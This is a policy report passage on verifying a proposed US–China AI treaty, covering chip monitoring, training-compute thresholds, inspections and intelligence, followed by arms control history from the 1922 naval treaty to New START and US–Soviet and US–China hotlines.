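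**Devices on or beside chips** could reduce the need for inspectors. A security feature inside a chip could keep a protected log of the chip's work. Alternatively, engineers could put a secure processor next to an existing chip and seal both in a box that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart estimate that such boxes would take one to three years to develop. An earlier estimate put secure chips two to five years away. More than a year later, in November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a draft treaty that still put them two to five years away, because they knew of no significant progress since the earlier estimate.

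Verification is as much a problem of trust as of engineering. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and Chinese officials are unlikely to trust an American company's chip to record either country's activity accurately. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), presented at a leading machine learning conference, proposes recording a fingerprint of all data that enters or leaves a group of chips, without requiring a processor that both sides trust. Inspectors could use the fingerprints to check an operator's later claims, but only for groups of chips they already know about.

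Secure hardware could also confirm that the model customers use is the one inspectors tested. Scher and Thiergart consider this problem nearly solved in theory for simple tests. They doubt that today's chips would withstand an attack by a government, or that today's tests reveal everything a model can do.

**Re-running samples** works like a tax audit. The operator keeps the data and settings of each training run, along with copies of the model saved along the way. Inspectors choose a stretch of training between two saved copies, repeat it on trusted computers and compare the result with the later copy. They need to repeat only a small part of the run. If an operator has falsified 5% of the stretches, and false ones always fail the comparison, checking 60 at random gives about a 95% chance of catching at least one.

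But even an accurate record may not account for all of a chip's time. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run declared at 10²⁵ FLOP may take 1.5 × 10²⁵. An operator who falsely claimed to be repeating calculations could hide 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of other work, five times the draft treaty's limit for an entire training run. The two countries would also need a data centre that both trust not to leak what it re-runs, and Scher and Thiergart think building one could take years.

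### Informants and spies

Anyone who works on a secret project might report it. If each person has a 1% chance of doing so in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one person reports it that year is 87% for a project of 200 people and 18% for a project of 20.

Real projects would be harder to penetrate than this, because a government would choose loyal staff and punish anyone who talked. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective, but Baker and colleagues say only that these methods are ready to use, and that their effectiveness depends on how many accomplices there are, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

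**National intelligence** doesn't require the other side's permission. Agencies could intercept messages, recruit informants or break into computers. These methods could find a small site that satellites would miss, but nobody outside the agencies can say how often. A government that discovers a violation this way may be unable to prove it to others without exposing its source.

### How many chips a forbidden run needs

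An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training keeps it busy 40% of the time, it performs about 3 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days. The draft treaty bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, so breaking that limit in 90 days would take roughly 320 of these chips.

A cluster of 320 H100s would be 20 times as large as the treaty would let anyone keep unmonitored in one place, but it would still be a small project. The chips would cost about $10 million at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, draw about a third of a megawatt, and fit in three or four shipping containers. The drafters assume that chips run at lower numerical precision, which doubles their speed, and are busy half the time. On those assumptions, about 130 would be enough.

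Companies train frontier models on a much larger scale. Scher and Thiergart cite public estimates that imply Google used 49,000 to 78,000 of its own chips to train Gemini Ultra. The largest data centres have the equivalent of more than 100,000 H100s, and one of that size would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours.

Better algorithms quickly reduce the number of chips a developer needs. With a tenfold gain in efficiency, 32 chips can produce in 90 days the same abilities that previously took 320 chips. The table applies this calculation to the limits in the draft treaty and in three other proposals collected by Koopmanschap and Barten.

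| Limit on training, in FLOP | Where it comes from | H100s needed for 90 days | After a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Draft treaty: permission needed above this | 3 | Less than 1 |
| 10²³ | Draft treaty: ban on further training of existing models | 32 | 3 |
| 10²⁴ | Draft treaty: ban on new training | 320 | 32 |
| 10²⁵ | Ban in one other proposal | 3,200 | 320 |
| 10²⁷ | Ban in two other proposals | 320,000 | 32,000 |

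A tenfold gain takes a little over two years at the threefold yearly improvement that the drafters cite. After that gain, 16 chips, which the draft treaty leaves unmonitored, would need six months to match a run that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today, or ten weeks on the drafters' assumptions. To keep the same protection, the treaty would have to lower the limit to one or two chips. Scher and colleagues mention lowering it to eight and admit that even 16 would be difficult to enforce.

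A higher limit of 10²⁷ is easier to police because exceeding it would take 320,000 chips, which would be very hard to hide. At the same rate of improvement, it would take about three years before 10,000 chips, roughly the smallest site that satellites can reliably find, could do the same computation. But the higher limit also lets companies build far more capable models in the meantime.

### What is hardest to check

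Small training runs are hard to detect, and a government could also hide a large run by splitting it across small sites. Scher and Thiergart describe 20 data centres with 5,000 chips each that train one model together. Each site would be too small for satellites to detect reliably. A government could easily afford this even if it cost 30% more than using a single site.

**Existing open-weight models** can run on a laptop if they are small enough, so inspectors cannot realistically find every copy. Sixteen chips can reach the draft treaty's limit on further training within months, even without better algorithms.

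**Secret algorithmic progress** may be worse, because the other side wouldn't know that it needed stricter limits. Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. If one country secretly made a similar discovery, 44 chips could do the work of 320, and its rival's inspectors would still be looking for 320.

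*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines ways to detect restricted AI research. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so inspectors could monitor their chips as well as the researchers. The paper also expects AI systems to automate much of the research, which would leave fewer people to interview and fewer who might report violations.

**Chips made or smuggled before the treaty** could supply a secret project for years. Plan A expects inspectors to miss 1.5% of 20.2 million chips, or about 300,000. If these are about as fast as H100s, they could perform nearly 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, about a thousand times the draft treaty's limit. They would become less useful with age, since AI chips usually last only a few years, but better algorithms would partly offset the loss.

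### Whether partial checking is enough

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a one-in-three chance of catching a cheat in time was enough to deter cheating. Several weak methods could together provide that chance. If satellites, whistleblowers and intelligence each had a 30% chance of exposing a secret project, and worked independently, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 66%. A project with 100,000 chips would be much more likely to be exposed, because it would need a large building, a lot of power and many staff.

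Scher and Thiergart think governments could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement, even if they needed to do so very soon, provided they let inspectors in.

But checks that deter cheating may still not reassure a nervous government. Suppose American officials think there is a 70% chance that China is complying, and their methods would expose 66% of violations. If they find nothing, their confidence rises to about 87%. That is still too low for the government in the earlier example, which expected a disaster if its rival cheated and so needed to be more than 90% confident for restraint to make sense. The methods might also fail together, since a government that can silence whistleblowers can probably mislead inspectors too.

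Compliance with a pause on AI development may become harder to check over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause during which computing power keeps growing. The more computing power there is, the sooner a secret project catches up with the most advanced AI from before the pause, and the less time the other country has to respond. Cooperation lasts only while the monitoring needed to deter such a project costs no more than either country gains from the agreement. In one version of the model, halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8. Cheaper monitoring delays the end of cooperation but doesn't prevent it, and the exact month depends on the model's assumptions.

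How much checking is enough depends on what a small secret project could achieve. If dangerous systems will need tens of thousands of chips for the next several years, governments could start to police a limit at that scale with methods they already have. The draft treaty sets its limit much lower, at 320 chips, because nobody knows how many chips a dangerous system would need. Checking compliance with that limit would depend far more on informants and spies than on satellites, and increasingly so with every improvement in algorithms that the treaty's research ban failed to stop.

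## What arms control shows about treaties between rivals

A treaty that limits AI would require each government to let its rival inspect a technology it would rather keep secret. Rivals have faced this problem with other weapons for a century and have seldom solved it. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, under a broad definition that includes terms imposed on the losers of wars. Even by that count, such agreements are only slightly more common than wars between states.

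In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that countries refuse arms control because inspectors would see too much. Someone who checks a military base for banned missiles also learns how to attack it. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat, but they think this can't be the whole answer, because a country could remove that fear by letting inspectors go wherever they liked.

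### How much inspection a deal needs, and how much it can bear

Their model has two states. One may secretly build a new weapon, and the other watches and can respond by arming or going to war. In each period, trying to build the weapon costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If the attempt hasn't succeeded yet, the watching state detects it with probability τ, which is higher if it can send inspectors. *S* is what the two states save by having a deal. *G* is what the first state gains from having the weapon, compared with being caught and punished. If we ignore the small discount for later periods, a deal can deter cheating when

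[λ + (1 − λ)τ]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

The left side is the benefit a cheating country would lose if exposed, multiplied by the chance of exposure. The right side is the expected gain from cheating. Finishing the weapon also exposes the cheating, because a finished weapon becomes known.

Suppose an attempt to cheat by building a weapon has a 10% chance of success and costs 1, the weapon is worth 60, and the deal saves 20. Cheating has an expected gain of 5, and a detection rate of about 17% is enough to deter it. If the weapon is worth 120, the detection rate has to be 50%.

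There is also an upper limit on inspections. If they reveal too much, the watching state gains more from using that information in a war or an arms race than from keeping the deal. If the inspected country can safely allow enough access for a detection rate of at most 30%, a deal is possible when the weapon is worth 60 but not when it is worth 120.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal would always be possible if inspectors learned only whether the other side was complying, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a state that discovered cheating would be no worse off than if it had never signed. They show in their online appendix that the main results still hold when both states can arm.

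The model also predicts which weapons are hardest to limit. Weapons that are small, quick to build or similar to civilian goods need more intrusive inspection. Inspection is riskier for secretive governments and at sites that hold other secrets. A ban on all nuclear weapons would need closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because a few hidden weapons matter more when nobody else has any.

### The evidence and other explanations

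Iraq is the two authors' starkest example. It had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that both concealed the programmes and protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Inspectors never got enough access to reassure the United States, which invaded in 2003 to remove weapons Iraq no longer had.

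The study also compares a proposed freeze on American and Soviet missiles, which failed in 1964, with SALT I, a similar agreement reached in 1972. SALT I succeeded because satellites had by then made it possible to count missile silos without inspectors. The arms races in the study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't show how much of the spending better inspections could have prevented.

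Other scholars put more weight on what governments want. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) asks why adversaries negotiate at all before considering how they could enforce a deal. Maurer (2018) finds in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that governments have sought disarmament, stability and advantage over their rivals, often all in the same treaty. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the two superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance. A weaker country that sees a treaty this way may refuse it even if the inspections are harmless.

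The model also assumes that states punish the cheating they detect. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is typically reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If so, better monitoring would deter less cheating than the formula suggests.

### Battleships, 1922

The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922. It allowed the United States and Britain each 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new battleship or battlecruiser could exceed 35,000 tons, and with a few exceptions the five countries stopped building them for ten years.

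The treaty had no inspectors. Battleships took years to build in open shipyards, and Coe and Vaynman cite British, French and American officials who thought nobody could build one without the others finding out. Spies might miss a ship slightly over the weight limit, but an excess that small mattered little.

The 1922 treaty's battleship limits held for over a decade, but the rivals competed in cruisers instead, because the treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number. Japan, which resented its smaller share of battleships, gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936.

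The same governments also discussed limits on aircraft but agreed on none. A factory that made airliners could soon make bombers, and the United States ruled out limits on military aircraft because nobody could separate the military industry from the civilian one. Inspectors had managed to police that distinction in defeated Germany, but Britain refused to allow inspections at home, partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war supplies had fallen.

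### Nuclear tests, 1963

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union spent years discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. By early 1963 it was asking for seven visits a year. The Soviet Union would allow no more than three, because it regarded inspection as a cover for spying.

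The Partial Test Ban Treaty avoided the dispute by banning only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. Aircraft, for example, could collect radioactive debris from a test in the atmosphere. Coe and Vaynman's theory would predict this limited ban.

None of the three countries tested a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere again, which greatly reduced fallout. But the ban barely slowed the arms race, and the United States and the Soviet Union then carried out more than a thousand tests underground. Some of these leaked radioactive material across borders, which the treaty forbids. The two governments complained to each other, but neither left the treaty.

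### Biological weapons, 1972

The Biological Weapons Convention bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins for use as weapons, but allows research for peaceful and protective purposes. It has no inspectors, and a country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its biological weapons programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug developer. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American intelligence agencies suspected the truth but learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Boris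 Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

Coe and Vaynman's model does not easily explain why anybody signed the Biological Weapons Convention, since neither satellites nor inspectors could check compliance. The most likely reason is that the United States thought it was giving up very little. President Richard Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, and American nuclear weapons could deter a biological attack. A government may sign a treaty it cannot verify if it thinks a rival would gain little by cheating, but that judgment is dangerous if the rival values the weapon more highly.

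Members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried to add inspections to the treaty. The United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would miss violations and expose the secrets of its drug companies and biodefence laboratories.

### Medium-range missiles, 1987

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Many were on mobile launchers that could move at night, so satellites alone couldn't count them.

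In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused. Coe and Vaynman report that American officials eventually decided they couldn't accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and how American factories worked. In the second round, the United States asked for access to one Soviet production plant. American engineers had a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals were using secrecy mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

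The final treaty let each side keep inspectors at one of the other's missile plants, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. Each side could also make 185 short-notice inspections over 13 years: 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. Other inspectors counted the missiles at the start and watched their destruction. By June 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American, according to *40 ročný odkaz z minulosti*, a Slovak retrospective (Nanias, 2026).

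Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in 2001, as planned. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The United States did not withdraw until August 2019, which gives some support to the complaint that it is slow to punish cheating. American officials also objected that the treaty left China free to build the same kind of missile.

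The theory explains the inspection design well, but politics had changed too. Vaynman argues in her book that political upheaval in a rival country can make arms control more likely, because it casts doubt on earlier beliefs about the rival and so makes a deal worth trying if it includes strict inspections. American officials had such doubts in 1987, when they disagreed about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate.

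### New START, 2011–2026

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each missile had a unique identifier, and each side could make 18 inspections a year. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that permanent monitoring at the Votkinsk missile plant had ended, but Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a missile left, so that American satellites could watch.

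Under New START, the United States and Russia each used all 18 of their inspections in 2011, and by 2012 they had exchanged more than 2,300 notices about their forces, according to the American government's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. Together they had made 328 inspections, close to the maximum, when the pandemic stopped the visits in March 2020. A week after invading Ukraine, Russia declared 1,474 deployed warheads, still under the treaty's limit, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*.

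Inspections never resumed. Russia blocked them in August 2022, complaining that its inspectors didn't have equal access, and in November it called off a meeting of the commission that handled such disputes. In February 2023 it suspended its participation. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that Putin demanded an end to American support for Ukraine as a condition for returning. Russia stopped sending data but promised to respect the numerical limits. In return, the United States stopped most of its reporting. The U.S. State Department (2023) said it would still warn Russia before launching ballistic missiles, because a separate 1988 agreement required it.

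American intelligence then had to monitor Russia without inspectors. The U.S. State Department (2025) could not certify that Russia was complying. It found no large breach but thought Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024.

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for one year after the treaty expired, without verification. Trump called it a good idea, but his government never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, reports that Trump wanted a better treaty and that his officials wanted it to cover more Russian weapons and address China's growing arsenal. Six days after the treaty expired, Russian Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov said Russia would keep within the old limits as long as the United States did.

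For the first time since 1972, no treaty limits American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that both countries could nearly double their deployed arsenals by loading warheads they have in storage. They could load bombers within days or weeks, but submarines would take many months.

The United States and Russia accepted inspections under New START for nine years. Russia gave them up because of the war in Ukraine, which was unrelated to the treaty. The treaty's end had little to do with inspectors seeing too much. A dispute over Taiwan could end an AI treaty in the same way.

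### China's own record

China has joined several arms control treaties but has never accepted a numerical limit on its nuclear arsenal.

| Agreement | China's position | Checks inside China |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Never signed; tested in the atmosphere until 1980 | None |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Joined in 1992 as a recognised nuclear power | Only at civilian sites that China offers |
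| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Joined in 1984 | None |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Ratified in 1997 | International inspectors visit military and commercial sites |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1996 | Signed in 1996, not ratified | Monitoring stations; no inspections until the treaty takes effect |
| INF Treaty and New START | Not a party | None |

The non-proliferation treaty lets China keep its nuclear weapons while forbidding most other countries from acquiring them. The chemical weapons treaty is more demanding, because it applies equally to all members and allows inspections of private factories. China has hosted hundreds of these inspections. But in recent years the State Department has said it cannot certify China's compliance, citing research on toxins and drugs that could be used as weapons.

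The United States has not ratified the comprehensive test ban either. American officials claim that China broke it in June 2020 with a secret explosion equivalent to 10 tons of TNT. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) describes quiet talks between the two governments about this allegation. CNN reported in October that China had proposed mutual visits to nuclear weapons laboratories, but senior Chinese officials denied it.

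China argues that the United States and Russia have far more nuclear weapons and should cut theirs before China accepts limits on its own. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*. But China is catching up, and the Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard*.

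Even talks about nuclear arms control have been fragile. American and Chinese officials met in November 2023, but China suspended the talks in 2024 over American trade restrictions and arms sales to Taiwan. The day after New START expired, China's disarmament ambassador said the country would not join nuclear disarmament negotiations "at this stage".

Trump called for three-way talks after Xi's visit in September 2026, and at Shenzhen on 19 November he, Xi and Putin agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no limits or steps towards them. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's published remarks left out the usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts first. The omission may be a small concession, or his position may not have changed. Trump told Fox News the same morning that Chinese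 officials had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons if they stopped building. The American military stockpile is about 3,700 warheads, so that cut would still have left it nearly three times the size of China's. Trump said such a cut would be hard for him.

China has been more willing to give warnings. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* points out that China told the United States in advance about missile tests in the Pacific in 2024 and 2026, although it rejects calls for a new agreement requiring such notices. The article also suggests that China might accept New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, since it is unlikely to reach that number. A limit that leaves room to catch up would be easier for Beijing to accept than one that locks in an American lead, as most proposed AI limits would.

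### Which treaties get signed

These cases can make treaties look more effective than they are. Governments mostly sign when they already want similar things, so a treaty may get credit for restraint that would have happened anyway. Nixon gave up biological weapons before the convention existed, and the countries that stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere could still test them underground. The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that countries that most need arms control are the least able to agree on it.

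Coe and Vaynman reduce this problem by studying failures as well as successes. Their best comparison is between the two rounds of INF talks, in which the same two countries negotiated over the same missiles. But they still chose which cases to study, and they rely on what officials said about inspections. Officials who don't want a treaty for other reasons can use inspections as an excuse.

Rivals have agreed on more than trivial matters. Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed weapons that both armies had deployed and valued. But in none of the cases here did a country that was behind in an important technology agree to stay behind for long. Japan accepted a smaller navy in 1922 and abandoned the arrangement within 15 years.

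### From missiles to AI

The interwar talks offer two precedents for AI. Like battleships, very large data centres take a long time to build and are hard to hide, since satellites can see them. Small training runs are more like the aircraft industry of the 1920s, since the same chips and skills serve civilian and military purposes. A treaty that limited only the largest training runs could be checked with the sort of evidence that worked for battleships in 1922. The draft treaty's ban on research would be about as hard to check as the ban on biological weapons.

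**Private ownership** need not prevent inspection. Companies own most frontier models, whereas governments owned the missiles destroyed under the INF Treaty, but the chemical treaty already lets international inspectors into private plants in both the United States and China. Protecting company secrets is harder. Inspectors can usually confirm that a chemical plant isn't making nerve gas without learning its owner's most valuable secrets, but reading an AI company's code would expose them. AI inspectors would need an equivalent of the sensor at Votkinsk, which let inspectors check one fact while revealing little else. Fingerprinting the data that enters and leaves a group of chips is an attempt at this.

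Coe and Vaynman also suggest using a neutral inspector, but they warn that each side must trust it to report cheating and keep everything else secret. The infiltration of the inspection teams in Iraq would give Beijing a reason to doubt that an inspector would keep its secrets.

**Economic value** is a bigger difference. A missile earns nothing, so a government that agrees to build fewer of them saves money, but limits on AI would also deprive both countries of useful products. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the interwar period, when governments could have made land forces easier to limit by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. They leave such bans out of their model, but the formula suggests that if lost business reduced the value of the deal in the earlier example from 20 to 8, the detection rate needed to deter cheating would rise from 17% to 58%.

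Fear of losing control of AI would reduce the need for inspections, because it lowers the value of cheating. If that value were 10 instead of 60 in this example, cheating would have no expected gain and the two sides would need no inspections.

AI is also harder to limit because it changes quickly. A battleship treaty could last 14 years because battleships in 1936 were still the same kind of weapon as in 1922. New START could use the same warhead limit for 15 years. A limit on training compute would have to keep falling as algorithms improve. The two governments would have to either renegotiate it constantly or let a joint body change it, and none of these five treaties gave anyone that power.

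## Whether hotlines and incident agreements work between rivals

Besides treaties limiting weapons, Washington and Moscow signed agreements to set up fast communication links and to prevent collisions between their ships and aircraft. Supporters of an AI incident channel cite these agreements as successes, but sceptics note that Chinese officials have often refused American calls when relations were worst.

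### The Moscow–Washington hotline

The 1963 Moscow-Washington hotline was a pair of teleprinters, not the red telephone shown in films. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) explains that officials thought leaders on a telephone might decide too quickly, lose their tempers or be mistranslated. Each side wrote in its own language, so both ends had Latin and Cyrillic machines, according to the website Crypto Museum.

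Accounts of the hotline's use differ. Simon and Simon know of 11 episodes during the Cold War, beginning with the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* puts the first use in November 1963, after President Kennedy's assassination. The historian Bernd Greiner, quoted in DW's *Ukraine war*, says that leaders never turned to it for an acute decision and used the telephone instead, but the messages from 1967 contradict him.

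President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Aleksey Kosygin, exchanged 19 messages between 5 and 10 June 1967, none longer than 500 words. The most useful was in effect an incident notification, sent on 8 June after Israeli forces mistakenly attacked the American surveillance ship USS *Liberty* and killed 34 people. As American forces rushed to the ship, Johnson assured Kosygin that they were not heading for Soviet forces in the Mediterranean, according to eNCA's *For 60 years, a hotline aims to keep cool*.

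The hotline was less useful for everything else. Neither side used it in the three weeks before the war, as the crisis built. On 10 June Kosygin used it to threaten military action if Israel didn't stop its advance. Simon and Simon conclude that it was a poor channel for negotiation, partly because messages arrived faster than diplomats could supply the information leaders needed to answer them.

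Later leaders used the hotline during the Indo-Pakistani war of 1971, the Arab-Israeli war of 1973 and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, though it did not reverse the invasion. Ruhl, who wants a similar line for AI, admits that its effect is hard to judge. Governments keep most crisis messages secret, and nobody can know how the Cold War would have gone without a hotline.

### Incidents at sea

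In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships often bumped each other on purpose, and their aircraft made mock attacks. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing everyone aboard, while making a close pass over the carrier USS *Essex*. The United States proposed talks that year, and the two navies later negotiated the Incidents at Sea Agreement in two sessions of nine days each, according to the encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. The governments signed it in May 1972.

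Pedrozo (2012), a former US Navy lawyer, sets out its rules in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*. Among other things, commanders had to:

- stay far enough away to avoid a collision, even when spying on the other side's ships
- keep out of the way of ships launching or recovering aircraft
- use agreed signals
- refrain from simulated attacks, from aerobatics over ships and from shining lights on a ship's bridge
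- warn sailors and pilots in advance of dangerous activities on the high seas

The agreement didn't limit how many ships either navy had or where they could sail. It also left out encounters between submarines. The Soviet side wanted fixed minimum distances, but the US Navy refused and still does.

The two navies met every year to review their complaints. For the first review, in 1973, Vice Admiral John Weinel told his American colleagues to take "no interest whatsoever in any kinds of secrets", as Winkler (2016) recounts in *Trust Began with a Lie*. The airline had lost the Soviet delegation's luggage. When Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev asked where it was, Weinel impulsively lied that the Americans were still searching it. For the rest of the visit, Alekseyev told people how honest Weinel was.

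The reviews survived much worse relations. In April 1980, a few months after the invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy accused Soviet forces of eight violations involving the USS *Harlan County*. The chief of naval operations considered postponing the next review. A Pentagon legal adviser argued against postponing it, saying the review was the place to seek redress (Winkler 2022, *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*). The Americans went to Moscow in May but declined lavish social events outside the capital.

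In September 1983 Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, and their ships then harassed the Americans and Japanese who were searching for the wreckage. The United States protested under the agreement. The admiral who commanded the US Pacific Fleet said the harassment then stopped.

#### What the counts can prove

Incidents fell from about 100 a year to 40 within two years of the agreement. Pedrozo takes these figures from an article by Eric McVadon, a retired American admiral. The figures don't show how either navy defined an incident.

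The incident counts also don't account for how often the ships met. Suppose 10% of 1,000 encounters went wrong in the first year, giving 100 incidents. If there were only 500 encounters two years later, 40 incidents would mean that 8% went wrong, so the crews would have become only slightly more careful. But the Soviet navy had been expanding rapidly, so a large drop in encounters is unlikely.

Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were also improving in 1972, so crews might have behaved better even without an agreement. The early 1980s are a better test because relations had collapsed. Winkler finds that incidents stayed well below the level before the agreement throughout its first decade. The American navy secretary said in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at a review, "those practices stopped". This is fairly good evidence that the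 agreement helped, although most of it comes from American officers who took part.

It is harder to show that the agreement prevented a war. Global Zero (2021), a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, notes that experts disagree about how likely such incidents are to escalate. The two navies had collided for years before 1972 without going to war.

The agreement also works only as well as governments want it to. Russia and the United States reaffirmed it in June 2016, after several aggressive encounters that year (Stars and Stripes, 2016). But dangerous passes continued, and in November 2017 a Russian fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol aircraft over the Black Sea, according to a U.S. Naval Institute article.

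### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

In September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in their capitals. Unlike a hotline for leaders, the centres handle routine traffic. Their staff work around the clock and send each other standard written messages, such as notices of missile launches and the data that arms treaties require.

They have also outlasted some of the treaties they served. After Russia suspended New START in 2023, it and the United States kept sending each other launch notices under their 1988 agreement. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) finds that modest, clearly defined agreements of this kind have been durable and successful. But the number of messages mainly shows that the offices work. A notice of a planned test does the sender little harm, and it isn't clear that either side would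 send an embarrassing one as promptly.

In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use the centres for urgent messages about cyber incidents. On 31 October 2016 the United States used the link to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. The Washington Post later reported that Russia confirmed receipt the next day but replied only after the election, when it denied interfering.

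### The American record with China

The United States and China have had a telephone line between their presidents since 1998 and the Defense Telephone Link since 2008. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) collects the crises in which American officials tried to use these lines or more ordinary channels.

| Crisis | American attempt | Chinese response |
|---|---|---|
| US aircraft bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999 | President Bill Clinton calls President Jiang Zemin | Jiang refuses the call for several days; China suspends military contacts |
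| An American EP-3 spy plane and a Chinese fighter collide, 2001 | The US ambassador calls the Foreign Ministry | The ministry answers after 12 hours |
| A Chinese ship seizes an American underwater drone, 2016 | The Americans ask for it back by radio | The ship acknowledges the messages, then ignores them |
| China fears an American attack, autumn 2020 | General Mark Milley calls his counterpart | The counterpart takes the call |
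| House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visits Taiwan, 2022 | Milley and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin try to reach their counterparts | Neither gets through |
| The US shoots down a Chinese balloon, 2023 | Austin requests a call on the Defense Telephone Link | China refuses |

Elmgren and Koh describe the first two differently, writing that calls on the presidential hotline went unanswered in both 1999 and 2001. The accounts of 1999 differ mostly in wording, since Clinton and Jiang did speak a week after the bombing. The accounts of 2001 may describe different calls, one on the hotline and one from the ambassador. Either way, the Americans couldn't reach anyone during the first hours, while China was holding the 24 people from the damaged plane. China released them after eleven days.

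Elmgren and Koh note that China didn't formally suspend the Defense Telephone Link in 2022 or 2023, but it cancelled other military talks after Pelosi's visit, which made the line unusable in practice. China's defence ministry said of the 2023 call about the balloon that the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere".

In 2020 the Pentagon learned that Chinese commanders feared Trump would attack China to help himself before the November election. According to Ruhl, Milley told his Chinese counterpart that if the United States were going to attack, "I'm going to call you ahead of time". Freeman and McFarland partly credit Track II contacts, who had passed these fears to the Pentagon.

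This list probably makes the channels look worse than they are, because refused calls during a public crisis make news and successful ones may stay secret. The public learned of Milley's call only because journalists wrote about it the following year.

### Why Beijing doesn't answer

Freeman and McFarland offer three main explanations. One, which their title calls "seatbelts for speeders", is that Beijing fears a reliable hotline would make the Americans feel safe enough to take more risks. Many of these crises began with American ships or planes operating near China, and Beijing wants those operations to stop.

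China may also benefit from a crisis. Chinese strategists write about crises as chances to show resolve and gain leverage. A government that answers the hotline at once and calms things down gives up that chance.

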